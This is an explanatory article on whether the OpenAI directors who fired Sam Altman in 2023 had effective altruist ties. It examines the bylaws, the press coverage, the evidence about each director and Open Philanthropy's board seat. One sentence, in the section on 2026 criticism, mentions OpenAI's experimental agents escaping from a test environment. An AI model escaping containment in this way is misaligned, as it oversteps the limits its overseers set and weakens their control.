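# Effective altruism and AI safety ties of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023

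## The OpenAI board, the firing and the movement in question

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board held an unusual amount of legal power over the company, which was worth some $80 billion. Directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo made the decision. Five days later Altman had the job back, and by the end of the month three of the four had left the board. Many commentators attributed the episode to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and called the directors an "effective altruist board". OpenAI had said that none of its directors was an effective altruist.

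### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate, which OpenAI sent to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), committed it to funding AI research for the public benefit and ruled out private gain. Training large AI models cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a Platformer newsletter article from the week of the firing, compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the corporation behind the Firefox browser.

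Investors in the subsidiary had a claim on possible profits but no say in how the nonprofit ran things. Microsoft had put in billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, and Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis how little they could do about the board. This should not have surprised them, since the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of its investment vehicles, has a warning that the duty to OpenAI's mission comes before any obligation to make a profit and that OpenAI may never make one.

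That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, says the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but the Charter uses the term more loosely than the law does. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) compared the phrase with OpenAI's acknowledgement that its directors still had the ordinary duties of people who run a nonprofit, which are owed to the corporation and its charitable purposes. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article from a Columbia Law School blog, concluded that if the directors were assessing in November 2023 whether Altman was advancing the nonprofit's purposes, they were doing what the law required of them. So a director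 who put safety ahead of revenue was following OpenAI's founding documents, and need not have taken the idea from any outside movement.

### Six directors, four votes

The board had six members on the morning of the firing. The dates in the table come from tax filings and archived web pages that the blogger Loeber collected the next day in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

| Director | Work in November 2023 | On the board since |
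|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | April 2018 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | 2018 |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University | September 2021 |

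Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were OpenAI employees. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were independent directors, meaning that they did not work for the company. OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement of the firing that they also held no equity in it.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left by July and the remaining six had not replaced them by November. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was stepping down because of conflicts with his investments; he had co-founded a competing company, Inflection AI. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, also left in March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July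 to run for president. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported that he was the third director to leave that year.

Dismissing Altman required the signatures of four of OpenAI's six directors. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016 make every director also a "member" of the corporation, and give only members the right to elect and remove directors. Members can remove a director with or without cause, and can do so in writing, without a meeting or advance notice, if a majority of all members sign.

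The rule is different for officers, including the chief executive. The board removes them, and it can act only at a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice (longer by post) or by the written consent of every director. Press accounts that describe a power to fire the chief executive without notice therefore conflate the rules for directors and officers. In practice the difference was small. Once four directors had signed a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board, those four were the whole board and could immediately end Altman's employment by unanimous written consent.

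The 2016 text caps the board at seven, but OpenAI had nine directors in 2022, so the directors must have amended at least that clause by then. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. In May 2026 David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, compared the old rules with the ones OpenAI adopted in October 2025. According to the summary of his analysis in the newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive, whereas it now takes two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

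Dismissing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote for it, so the three independent directors and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its senior scientists, all had to agree.

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. One of them could not have blocked it by vote alone, since the four directors who fired Altman would have been a majority of seven, but might have changed someone's mind or warned Altman. With two of them on the board, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

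### From firing to reinstatement

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* in the AI newsletter *The Batch*. They told Altman on a video call around noon in San Francisco the next day. OpenAI announced the firing shortly afterwards and said the reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Former directors repeated that charge under oath in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and the board seat and was to stay on as president, but resigned within hours, as Giles (2023) reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, which Murati also wanted, and Altman came to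 the office on Sunday to negotiate. Instead the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, which gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday 20 November more than 700 of roughly 750 employees (745 of 770 by later counts) signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for taking part in the firing. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, also in *The Batch*. The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November, though most accounts date it to the 22nd. Altman officially became chief executive again on 29 November, when OpenAI confirmed his return and a new board of three, according to *Sam Altman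 is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023).

### Who left the board, and how

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back* remarked that academics and researchers had given way to people from business and technology. OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists D'Angelo among the directors of the nonprofit, which has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

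The common statement that Altman's return "removed" the directors who had opposed it may be imprecise. Toner (2023) wrote on the day of the formal handover, "Today, I officially resigned from the OpenAI board". When Altman and Taylor set out the settlement in messages to staff, Altman thanked Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo for working with him towards it. He also wrote warmly of Sutskever and hoped that they would continue working together, but said that Sutskever would "no longer serve on the board", without explaining whether he had resigned.

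Under the bylaws, only sitting directors could remove a director, and after 17 November the only directors were the four who had dismissed Altman, so the change of board had to happen more or less by agreement. Microsoft, the other investors and the staff had no vote. But the staff could walk out and leave the board in charge of very little, and their letter made the board's resignation a condition of staying. Fortune (2024) described Toner as having resigned, but also described Altman as returning "empowered by a new board". Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, told California's attorney general in a letter that the board seemed to have been "replaced" for trying to exercise its core duties. "Removed" is a fair description of the pressure on the three directors but a wrong one of the procedure, at least for Toner.

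### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among young philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its central question is where a given amount of money, or a working life, would do the most good. The answer may not be one of the usual charities, because some ways of helping cost thousands of times less than others for the same benefit. Many effective altruists give to cheap health measures in poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria. Others work against factory farming. A third group tries to prevent disasters that could kill much of humanity or end its future, mainly engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The movement has its own charities, funders, conferences and careers advisers. It has no formal membership, so people can adopt or drop the name as they like, and some who work at its organisations have never used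 it.

For a while the movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had followed advice then popular among effective altruists to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job and donate the income. FTX's charitable arm promised large sums to the movement's projects, including AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of customers' deposits for other purposes. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Platformer wrote that the movement's reputation had "cratered" along with his fortune, and calling a director an effective altruist in November 2023 was seldom neutral.

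AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Platformer recounted that effective altruist groups were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI, well before large language models were widely available, when few other donors were interested. Much of the field developed with that funding. But many people came to the same concern by other routes. In its 2017 registration with California, when its listed directors and officers were Altman, Musk and two early staff members, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". Altman's message to staff in November 2023 promised more investment in safety and praised Shear's "dedication to AI safety". Concern about AI is not enough to make someone an effective altruist, and an effective altruist who gives everything to malaria charities may have no opinion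 about AI.

Two of the movement's organisations come up repeatedly in the backgrounds of OpenAI's directors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was for years the largest funder of effective altruist projects. Effective Ventures UK is a charity that was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the movement's conferences, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

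## What the label "EA board" claimed and how to test it

### Before the firing

Four days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, the company denied that the board included any effective altruists. The denial appeared in an article on the technology news site VentureBeat about the directors' power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. The reporter, Sharon Goldman, announced the article on 13 November 2023 in a post that The AI Daily Brief reproduced. Goldman wrote in the article, which Fanatical Futurist reprinted as *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner "all have been tied to the Effective Altruism movement", but did not explain how.

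An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The spokesperson added that when the three independent directors dealt with the movement, it was to discuss AI safety or to offer the view of "someone not closely involved in the group". Goldman quoted no director on the subject, so this was the company's description of its directors and tells us little about how they would have described themselves.

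Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mocked the denial within days. It pointed out that Toner had written for the movement's website in 2020 about staying motivated while feeling responsible for the world's problems, and that McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures. That is real evidence about two directors. But the article said that "most of these people" had ties to the movement, and on the other four of the six directors it offered little more than a hint that readers should look up old search results for Altman. It also described effective altruism as a plan to get very rich and then give the money away. That is earning to give, which is only one of the things effective altruists do.

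The Wall Street Journal reported after the firing that OpenAI executives and employees had grown increasingly worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it. On 15 November, two days before the firing, they discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal explained as putting more distance between OpenAI and the movement. Some of the fears centred on Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy and had just published a paper praising the safety practices of Anthropic, a competitor.

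Sutskever had begun to turn against Altman before this exchange, although it may have hardened his view. Some readers mistook it for the turning point. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes secret memos that Sutskever sent to the other three directors that autumn, after weeks of furtive discussions about whether Altman was fit to run the company. The Slack discussion shows that the label was a problem for OpenAI's public image before anyone used it to explain the firing, so the company had a motive to deny it.

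### After the firing

After the board fired Altman, people began using the label to explain the decision. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. He also dismissed directors with "fancy titles" and gave Toner's as the example.

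Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if "this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI", then the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel" is a derogatory term for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Armstrong did not claim to know whether it was such a coup, but his description treats a movement, an attitude to progress and a field of research as one thing. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, published in Fortune on 20 November, Roberts (2023) quoted the remark and made the narrower claim that Toner and McCauley "have ties" to the movement. Roberts thought it unclear whether Sutskever was "officially" in the effective altruist camp, although the movement has no official membership.

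Writers applied the label to different numbers of directors. Platformer, like Roberts, counted two, saying that Toner and McCauley "have worked in the effective altruism movement". Semafor counted three, adding D'Angelo. The Daily Beast opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* found "tacit and explicit links" for every director who remained after the firing. It cited posts held by Toner and McCauley and beliefs held by Sutskever. It cited nothing for D'Angelo and instead discussed the opinions of Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, who was not a director.

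Orlowski (2023) made the strongest claim in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, writing on 26 November that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and could fire the chief executive if OpenAI strayed from the movement's principles. The principles in OpenAI's founding certificate were public benefit and no private gain, not those of effective altruism. Capital Brief's *I love you all (except for you)* only called Toner an "effective altruist". McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley*, described the movement's influence across several AI companies, and their headline continued "and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI".

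This story was useful to Altman's side. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's article, the political strategist Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman, presented the firing as a coup by rogue effective altruists and urged a social media campaign. Lehane's job and Khosla's investment are reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't make the story false. OpenAI's worries about its image are likewise a reason to be wary of the denial.

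Effective altruists disagreed among themselves about the label. One member of the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate, objected in the discussion *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* that talk of "EAs" leaving the board was "tribal" and put too much weight on the directors' identity. Another replied that it was "literally accurate" because the two effective altruists on the board had left. The opening post noted that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had said in 2017 that he liked effective altruism, but no one has called the new board an effective altruist board because of this.

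In autumn 2026 the movement came under attack again, this time from the American government. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", as *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported. By then critics mostly cited events more recent than Altman's firing. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) discussed an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) used the same resignation, an open letter by AI company staff, and a July incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment. The 2023 firing seems to survive more as an example people take for granted. In *OpenAI announces new members to board of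 directors*, a later EA Forum discussion, one member said the firing had not been an attempted effective altruist coup, but complained that many people had a coup as their "cached explanation", one they remember and don't recheck.

### Four claims in one phrase

Most of these writers used the word "ties" or something like it, and the word covers anything from running a charity to knowing someone who does. A phrase such as "effective altruist board" can mean at least four things:

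1. The directors were effective altruists.
2. The directors had institutional ties to the movement, meaning documented jobs, governing posts or grants.
3. Effective altruist organisations held or controlled seats on the board.
4. Effective altruist beliefs caused the firing.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Someone can be an effective altruist without any institutional tie. In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge called Giving What We Can, whose signers promise to donate at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. A software engineer who signs it and gives the money away every year has as good a claim to be called an effective altruist as anyone, and may never have visited one of the movement's offices.

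A director's ties to an organisation do not put that organisation on the board. Under the bylaws, no outside body could appoint or recall a director, because only sitting directors could elect new ones. An organisation might still obtain a seat by agreement, for example alongside a grant, but holding a seat is different from controlling it. An organisation holds a seat, in the ordinary sense, when one of its officers sits on the board. It controls the seat only if it can choose the director's successor or tell the director how to vote.

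Even if an organisation did control a seat, the firing might have had nothing to do with effective altruism. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid, and a director could object to a chief executive misleading the board without being an effective altruist. A director with no connection to the movement might also have voted to dismiss Altman out of fear of what AI could do. The number of ties between the directors and the movement therefore does not show whether effective altruist beliefs caused the firing.

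People moved between these claims without noticing, sometimes within a sentence. The Daily Beast said that everyone who voted for the firing believed AI might wipe out humanity, which it called a key tenet of effective altruism, and concluded that the firing "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". It did not connect the belief to the vote. Members of the movement made the same mistake. In *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread*, another EA Forum discussion, a commenter wrote that "EA" had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility "in exchange for a board seat", mostly refraining from criticising him, and then firing him without warning. This treats a funder's grant in 2017 and the votes of four people in 2023 as the work of a single actor, but the movement has no central body that could have planned them.

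### Ranking the evidence

Documents and interviews can settle much of the first two claims, but some kinds of evidence are far stronger than others. As a rule of thumb, the strongest is a person's own statement, followed by a governing post at an effective altruist organisation, a job at one, a job at an organisation funded by one, shared concern about AI, and acquaintance with people in the movement.

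A person's own statement comes first because effective altruism has no list of members to check it against. If someone says "I am an effective altruist", that mostly settles the question. But people have reasons to exaggerate or play down their ties. Before FTX collapsed, the name could help someone with the movement's funders and charities. Afterwards, as Gizmodo remarked, many people tried to distance themselves. A denial from late 2023 is therefore weaker evidence than one from 2019, when it could have meant losing that help. A company spokesperson's statement is a poor substitute for the person's own.

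A seat on the board of an effective altruist charity proves an institutional tie and is strong evidence of commitment. Trustees are legally responsible for the charity, and public registers usually show when they joined and left. They don't have to share all its beliefs, since charities also recruit trustees for their legal or financial skills. Writers can also get the post wrong. Gizmodo put McCauley on the board of Effective Ventures and said Effective Ventures "funds" the Centre for Effective Altruism, while The Daily Beast put her on the "UK board" of the Centre. Effective Ventures UK was the Centre's legal home.

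Employment is a little weaker as evidence. It shows that someone worked towards an organisation's aims, but people also take jobs for the salary or because the work is interesting, and then they leave. The Daily Beast made too much of Toner's old job at Open Philanthropy. It cited a profile according to which her role was to help the organisation grow from $10 million in grants a year to more than $200 million, and inferred that she "likely directed a large part" of the $300 million it had spent on AI risk. Helping a grantmaker expand doesn't mean that she decided who got the money.

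Funding is much weaker evidence of a tie when the money goes to a person's employer. Toner's employer in 2023, CSET, began with Open Philanthropy money, but staff at a research centre may never meet the funder or know what it believes. Counting an employer's funding as a personal tie also gives absurd results. It would tie Altman to the movement, because OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. It would also tie the Semafor journalists who counted effective altruists on OpenAI's board. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, an article in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, noted that Sam Bankman-Fried had put in $10 million of the $25 million that Semafor raised before its launch. An employer's funding can still matter, especially when the person negotiated the grant or depends on its renewal, but that requires evidence.

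Shared concern about AI is even weaker evidence of effective altruism, because so many people have it. Semafor described Sutskever's views on AI as "generally sympathetic to EA", and Obsolete asked whether the same applied to Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who both worried about superintelligent machines. Altman would also meet this test, since he signed a public statement about the dangers of AI in May 2023, along with hundreds of researchers and other prominent people. By 2026, so would most Americans. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of them said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Concern about AI is relevant to why a director voted as they did, but it is nearly useless for telling effective altruists from everyone else.

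Acquaintance with effective altruists is the weakest evidence for the label. The people who built the AI industry in San Francisco knew one another, often well. The Wall Street Journal's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* describes Brockman at a shared house in early 2016, debating how to build AI with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Brockman became interested in some effective altruist ideas through Karnofsky. His connections would make him look like an insider, yet the supposed effective altruist board removed him as chair.

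Dates matter for all six. Toner's post on the movement's website is from 2020, so it is better evidence of her interests when she joined OpenAI's board in September 2021 than in November 2023. McCauley joined the board in 2018. If she became a trustee of Effective Ventures UK only later, the trusteeship cannot be why OpenAI chose her, though it could still have influenced her vote. A tie that began after the firing could explain neither a director's appointment nor her vote, and a job that ended years before the vote does not establish a loyalty at the time of the vote.

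Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent of one another, but often they are not. Wang tried to link two organisers of the 2026 open letter to effective altruism. One of them, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received FTX money. This is a reasonable case because it includes things that Hedley did. The case against the other, Steven Adler, consists of a former employer whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and a donation to a political committee that got most of its money from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. None of this is something that Adler said or did as an effective altruist, and it looks substantial only because it appears next to the case against Hedley.

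### Semafor counted too many, OpenAI too few

In the week after the firing, Semafor reported that people with "deep ties to effective altruism" held three of the six board seats, and named Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Obsolete examined the three pieces of evidence Semafor had offered for D'Angelo's ties. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy; he was on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company; and he had voiced worries about AI like those of effective altruists, a claim for which Semafor gave no source. The first two both concern his acquaintance with Moskovitz, and Asana is a business, not an effective altruist organization. The third would show only that he shared a concern with effective altruists.

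Lovely asked several long-standing effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none of them thought he was one. Lovely also searched the EA Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Mentions are a crude measure of ties to EA, since forum users also write about the movement's opponents and might never mention a private donor. Still, the lack of any mention makes it hard to believe that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement.

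Wrongly counting D'Angelo as an effective altruist changes the story considerably. If he were one, effective altruists would have supplied three of the four votes against Altman and needed to persuade only Sutskever. Without him they supplied two, and the other two came from D'Angelo and Sutskever, neither of whom had an institutional tie to effective altruism in Semafor's account. An explanation of the vote then has to include why those two agreed.

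OpenAI made the opposite mistake in its denial, which began by saying that none of its directors was an effective altruist. Obsolete and The Daily Beast both rejected the denial, which The Daily Beast called "quickly debunked", and both pointed to the records of Toner and McCauley. Strictly speaking, those records don't disprove the denial's first sentence, which was close to impossible to disprove because a person can spend years in the movement's institutions without calling themselves an effective altruist.

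The rest of the spokesperson's statement was easier to check, but most of the critics ignored it. It portrayed the independent directors as outsiders who talked to effective altruists about AI safety or lent them an outside view. That might describe D'Angelo, but it does not describe McCauley if, as Gizmodo and The Daily Beast reported at the time, she sat on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. A trustee is responsible for the charity and can hardly be "someone not closely involved". OpenAI could have given the much stronger answer that two of its directors had worked with effective altruist organisations but did not consider themselves effective altruists, though it would first have had to confirm this with them.

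## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the seat Toner filled

The claim about seats is the best documented of those behind the label "effective altruist board". Holden Karnofsky, who ran the effective altruist organisation Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant and served until 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, became a director at about the time he left. Many people concluded that she had taken over a seat belonging to Open Philanthropy, which would mean that an effective altruist funder had a vote in the firing of Altman.

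### Thirty million dollars and a director

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the grant in March 2017. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board, and he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, published the same terms. OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed this broader grant.

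Open Philanthropy openly said that it wanted the seat more than it wanted to fund OpenAI's research. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, the few organisations building it would probably have far more influence over the outcome than charities that only worked on the risks. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of those organisations, and in 2017 it saw two good candidates, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind.

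Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for more research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and for serious analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause. OpenAI had launched with the idea of distributing AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might backfire if laboratories turned out to need secrecy to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, and it described OpenAI's leadership, which included Altman and Brockman, as "highly value-aligned with us".

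The grant was large for OpenAI at the time, though small next to the $1 billion in pledges its founders announced in 2015. Elon Musk, whose lawsuit centred on his early donations, gave $38 million, according to his lawyer's closing argument in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Open Philanthropy's grant was about four fifths of that amount. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 400 times as much as the grant. Any influence Open Philanthropy had as a funder in 2017 had largely disappeared by the time of the firing.

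The grant had critics from the start. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. (He is not the Reid Hoffman who sat on OpenAI's board.) He argued that if the money did not mean much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. On this view, Open Philanthropy was lending OpenAI its reputation at least as much as it was buying influence. The comparison with Musk's donations suggests that the money did matter to OpenAI, but OpenAI could easily have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

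Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These relationships matter to the grant because Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought. It did not explain how much it had relied on Amodei and Christiano for that judgement, or whether others had checked it.

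### How Karnofsky left and Toner arrived

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than four years. The tax filings Loeber collected list him as one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of eight at the end of 2020. A ninth director joined in May 2021.

In 2017 the obvious worry about Karnofsky was that he might be too generous to OpenAI, since people close to him worked there. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which became one of its main competitors. Karnofsky had married Daniela, so as an OpenAI director he could see the company's confidential plans while married to a founder of its rival. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing this potential conflict of interest.

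OpenAI did not announce Karnofsky's departure, and the exact date is unknown. It announced Toner's appointment on 8 September, but Loeber's archived copies of the website show that it did not replace Karnofsky's name with Toner's on its list of directors until between October and November. The 2021 tax filing lists both, as it would anyone who served during the year. They may have overlapped for a few weeks, and Karnofsky could then have voted on her election, but nobody has established that they overlapped.

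In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) attributed Toner's appointment to her expertise in AI policy and her knowledge of AI in China. Brockman said he valued her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI", and Altman praised her understanding of the field "with an emphasis on safety". OpenAI mentioned her former job at Open Philanthropy in a sentence about her career, but did not mention Karnofsky or a reserved seat.

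Toner gave a similar explanation in 2025 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. She thought OpenAI had invited her partly because she had several years' experience in AI policy when few people did, and partly for her knowledge of China and national security. She added that she had taken the idea of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's mission, seriously for years, which was unusual in 2021. She had also known many of the people at OpenAI since its early days, when she was working in San Francisco. She did not say who had first suggested her, perhaps because nobody asked, or because she still feels obliged to keep the board's conversations confidential, as she said later in the interview.

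*The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview from December 2023 reprinted by Kanebridge News, connects Toner to Karnofsky more directly, describing her as having "succeeded her former manager" on the board after he stepped down. "Succeeded" gives the correct order of events but doesn't establish whether he chose her, recommended her or just left a seat that the board then filled.

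Sworn testimony has not settled this either. Musk's lawyers played a video of Toner's deposition to the jury in May 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* covers how little Altman's management told the directors, but not how Toner became one.

### Owned, recommended or independent

Open Philanthropy may have controlled the seat and appointed Toner to it. Alternatively, Karnofsky may have recommended her as his successor and left the decision to the board, or the board may have found and chosen her without him.

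The day after the firing, Loeber wrote that Karnofsky's seat "appeared to be permanent", inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to fill it, and in a footnote called it "bought-and-paid-for". That last phrase is rough but not unfair as a description of 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a grant mainly to secure a partnership that included a seat. But Loeber cited no document showing that the seat was permanent. A reader commented that the arrangement had lasted only three years and had long since expired, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced her onto the board.

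Karnofsky's own description fits the reader's version better. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the deal had included a place on the board for Open Philanthropy "for a few years", which would let it help with governance at an early stage. This confirms that he saw the seat as temporary and as Open Philanthropy's, not merely as a personal honour. He said this ten months before the firing, when he had no need to defend anyone's vote against Altman.

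The grant's three-year term ended in 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. Either the two sides had agreed on a longer period for the seat or the other directors were content to keep him. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review at the end of the grant before deciding on any renewal, but it did not publish a term for the seat or any right to name his successor.

Any right for Open Philanthropy to fill the seat would have been hard to make binding, because only the sitting directors could elect a new one. They could have promised to elect Open Philanthropy's candidate, but the promise would have depended on their goodwill. Altman evidently did not think Toner's seat was protected in 2023. That autumn he tried to persuade the other directors to remove her, according to people the Wall Street Journal interviewed. After she resigned, nobody from Open Philanthropy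 took the seat.

It is much more plausible that Karnofsky recommended Toner. He had managed her at Open Philanthropy, he was leaving because of a conflict that did not apply to her in the same way, and the timing of her appointment fits. Departing directors often suggest a replacement, and it would be odd if the other directors had appointed his former employee without asking what he thought of her. But this is an inference, since neither Karnofsky nor Toner seems to have said publicly that he recommended her.

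The case that OpenAI chose Toner entirely independently of Open Philanthropy is weaker, but it has some support. Altman and Brockman did not need Karnofsky to find Toner, since she had known people at the company for years. OpenAI also seems to have been looking for directors with her kind of background. In May 2021, four months before she joined, it appointed Will Hurd, who had been a CIA officer before he was a congressman. Adding two directors with national security expertise in one year looks more like OpenAI's plan than Open Philanthropy's.

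The most likely explanation combines the last two. Karnofsky probably recommended Toner, or at least supported her, and the board elected her for her expertise. He had at most one of the nine votes. Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the chairman, both welcomed her by name, so if Karnofsky was placing a fellow effective altruist on the board, they helped him do it.

Critics of this version fairly object that if Karnofsky's marriage was reason enough for him to leave, it was also a reason to be careful about his advice on who should replace him. The other directors could allow for that because several of them had worked with the Amodeis and knew he had married Daniela Amodei.

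Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist organisation, held a seat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, in the sense that its executive sat there by agreement. Nothing public shows that it held one when the board fired Altman in November 2023. By then Toner worked for a university research centre and had left Open Philanthropy years earlier.

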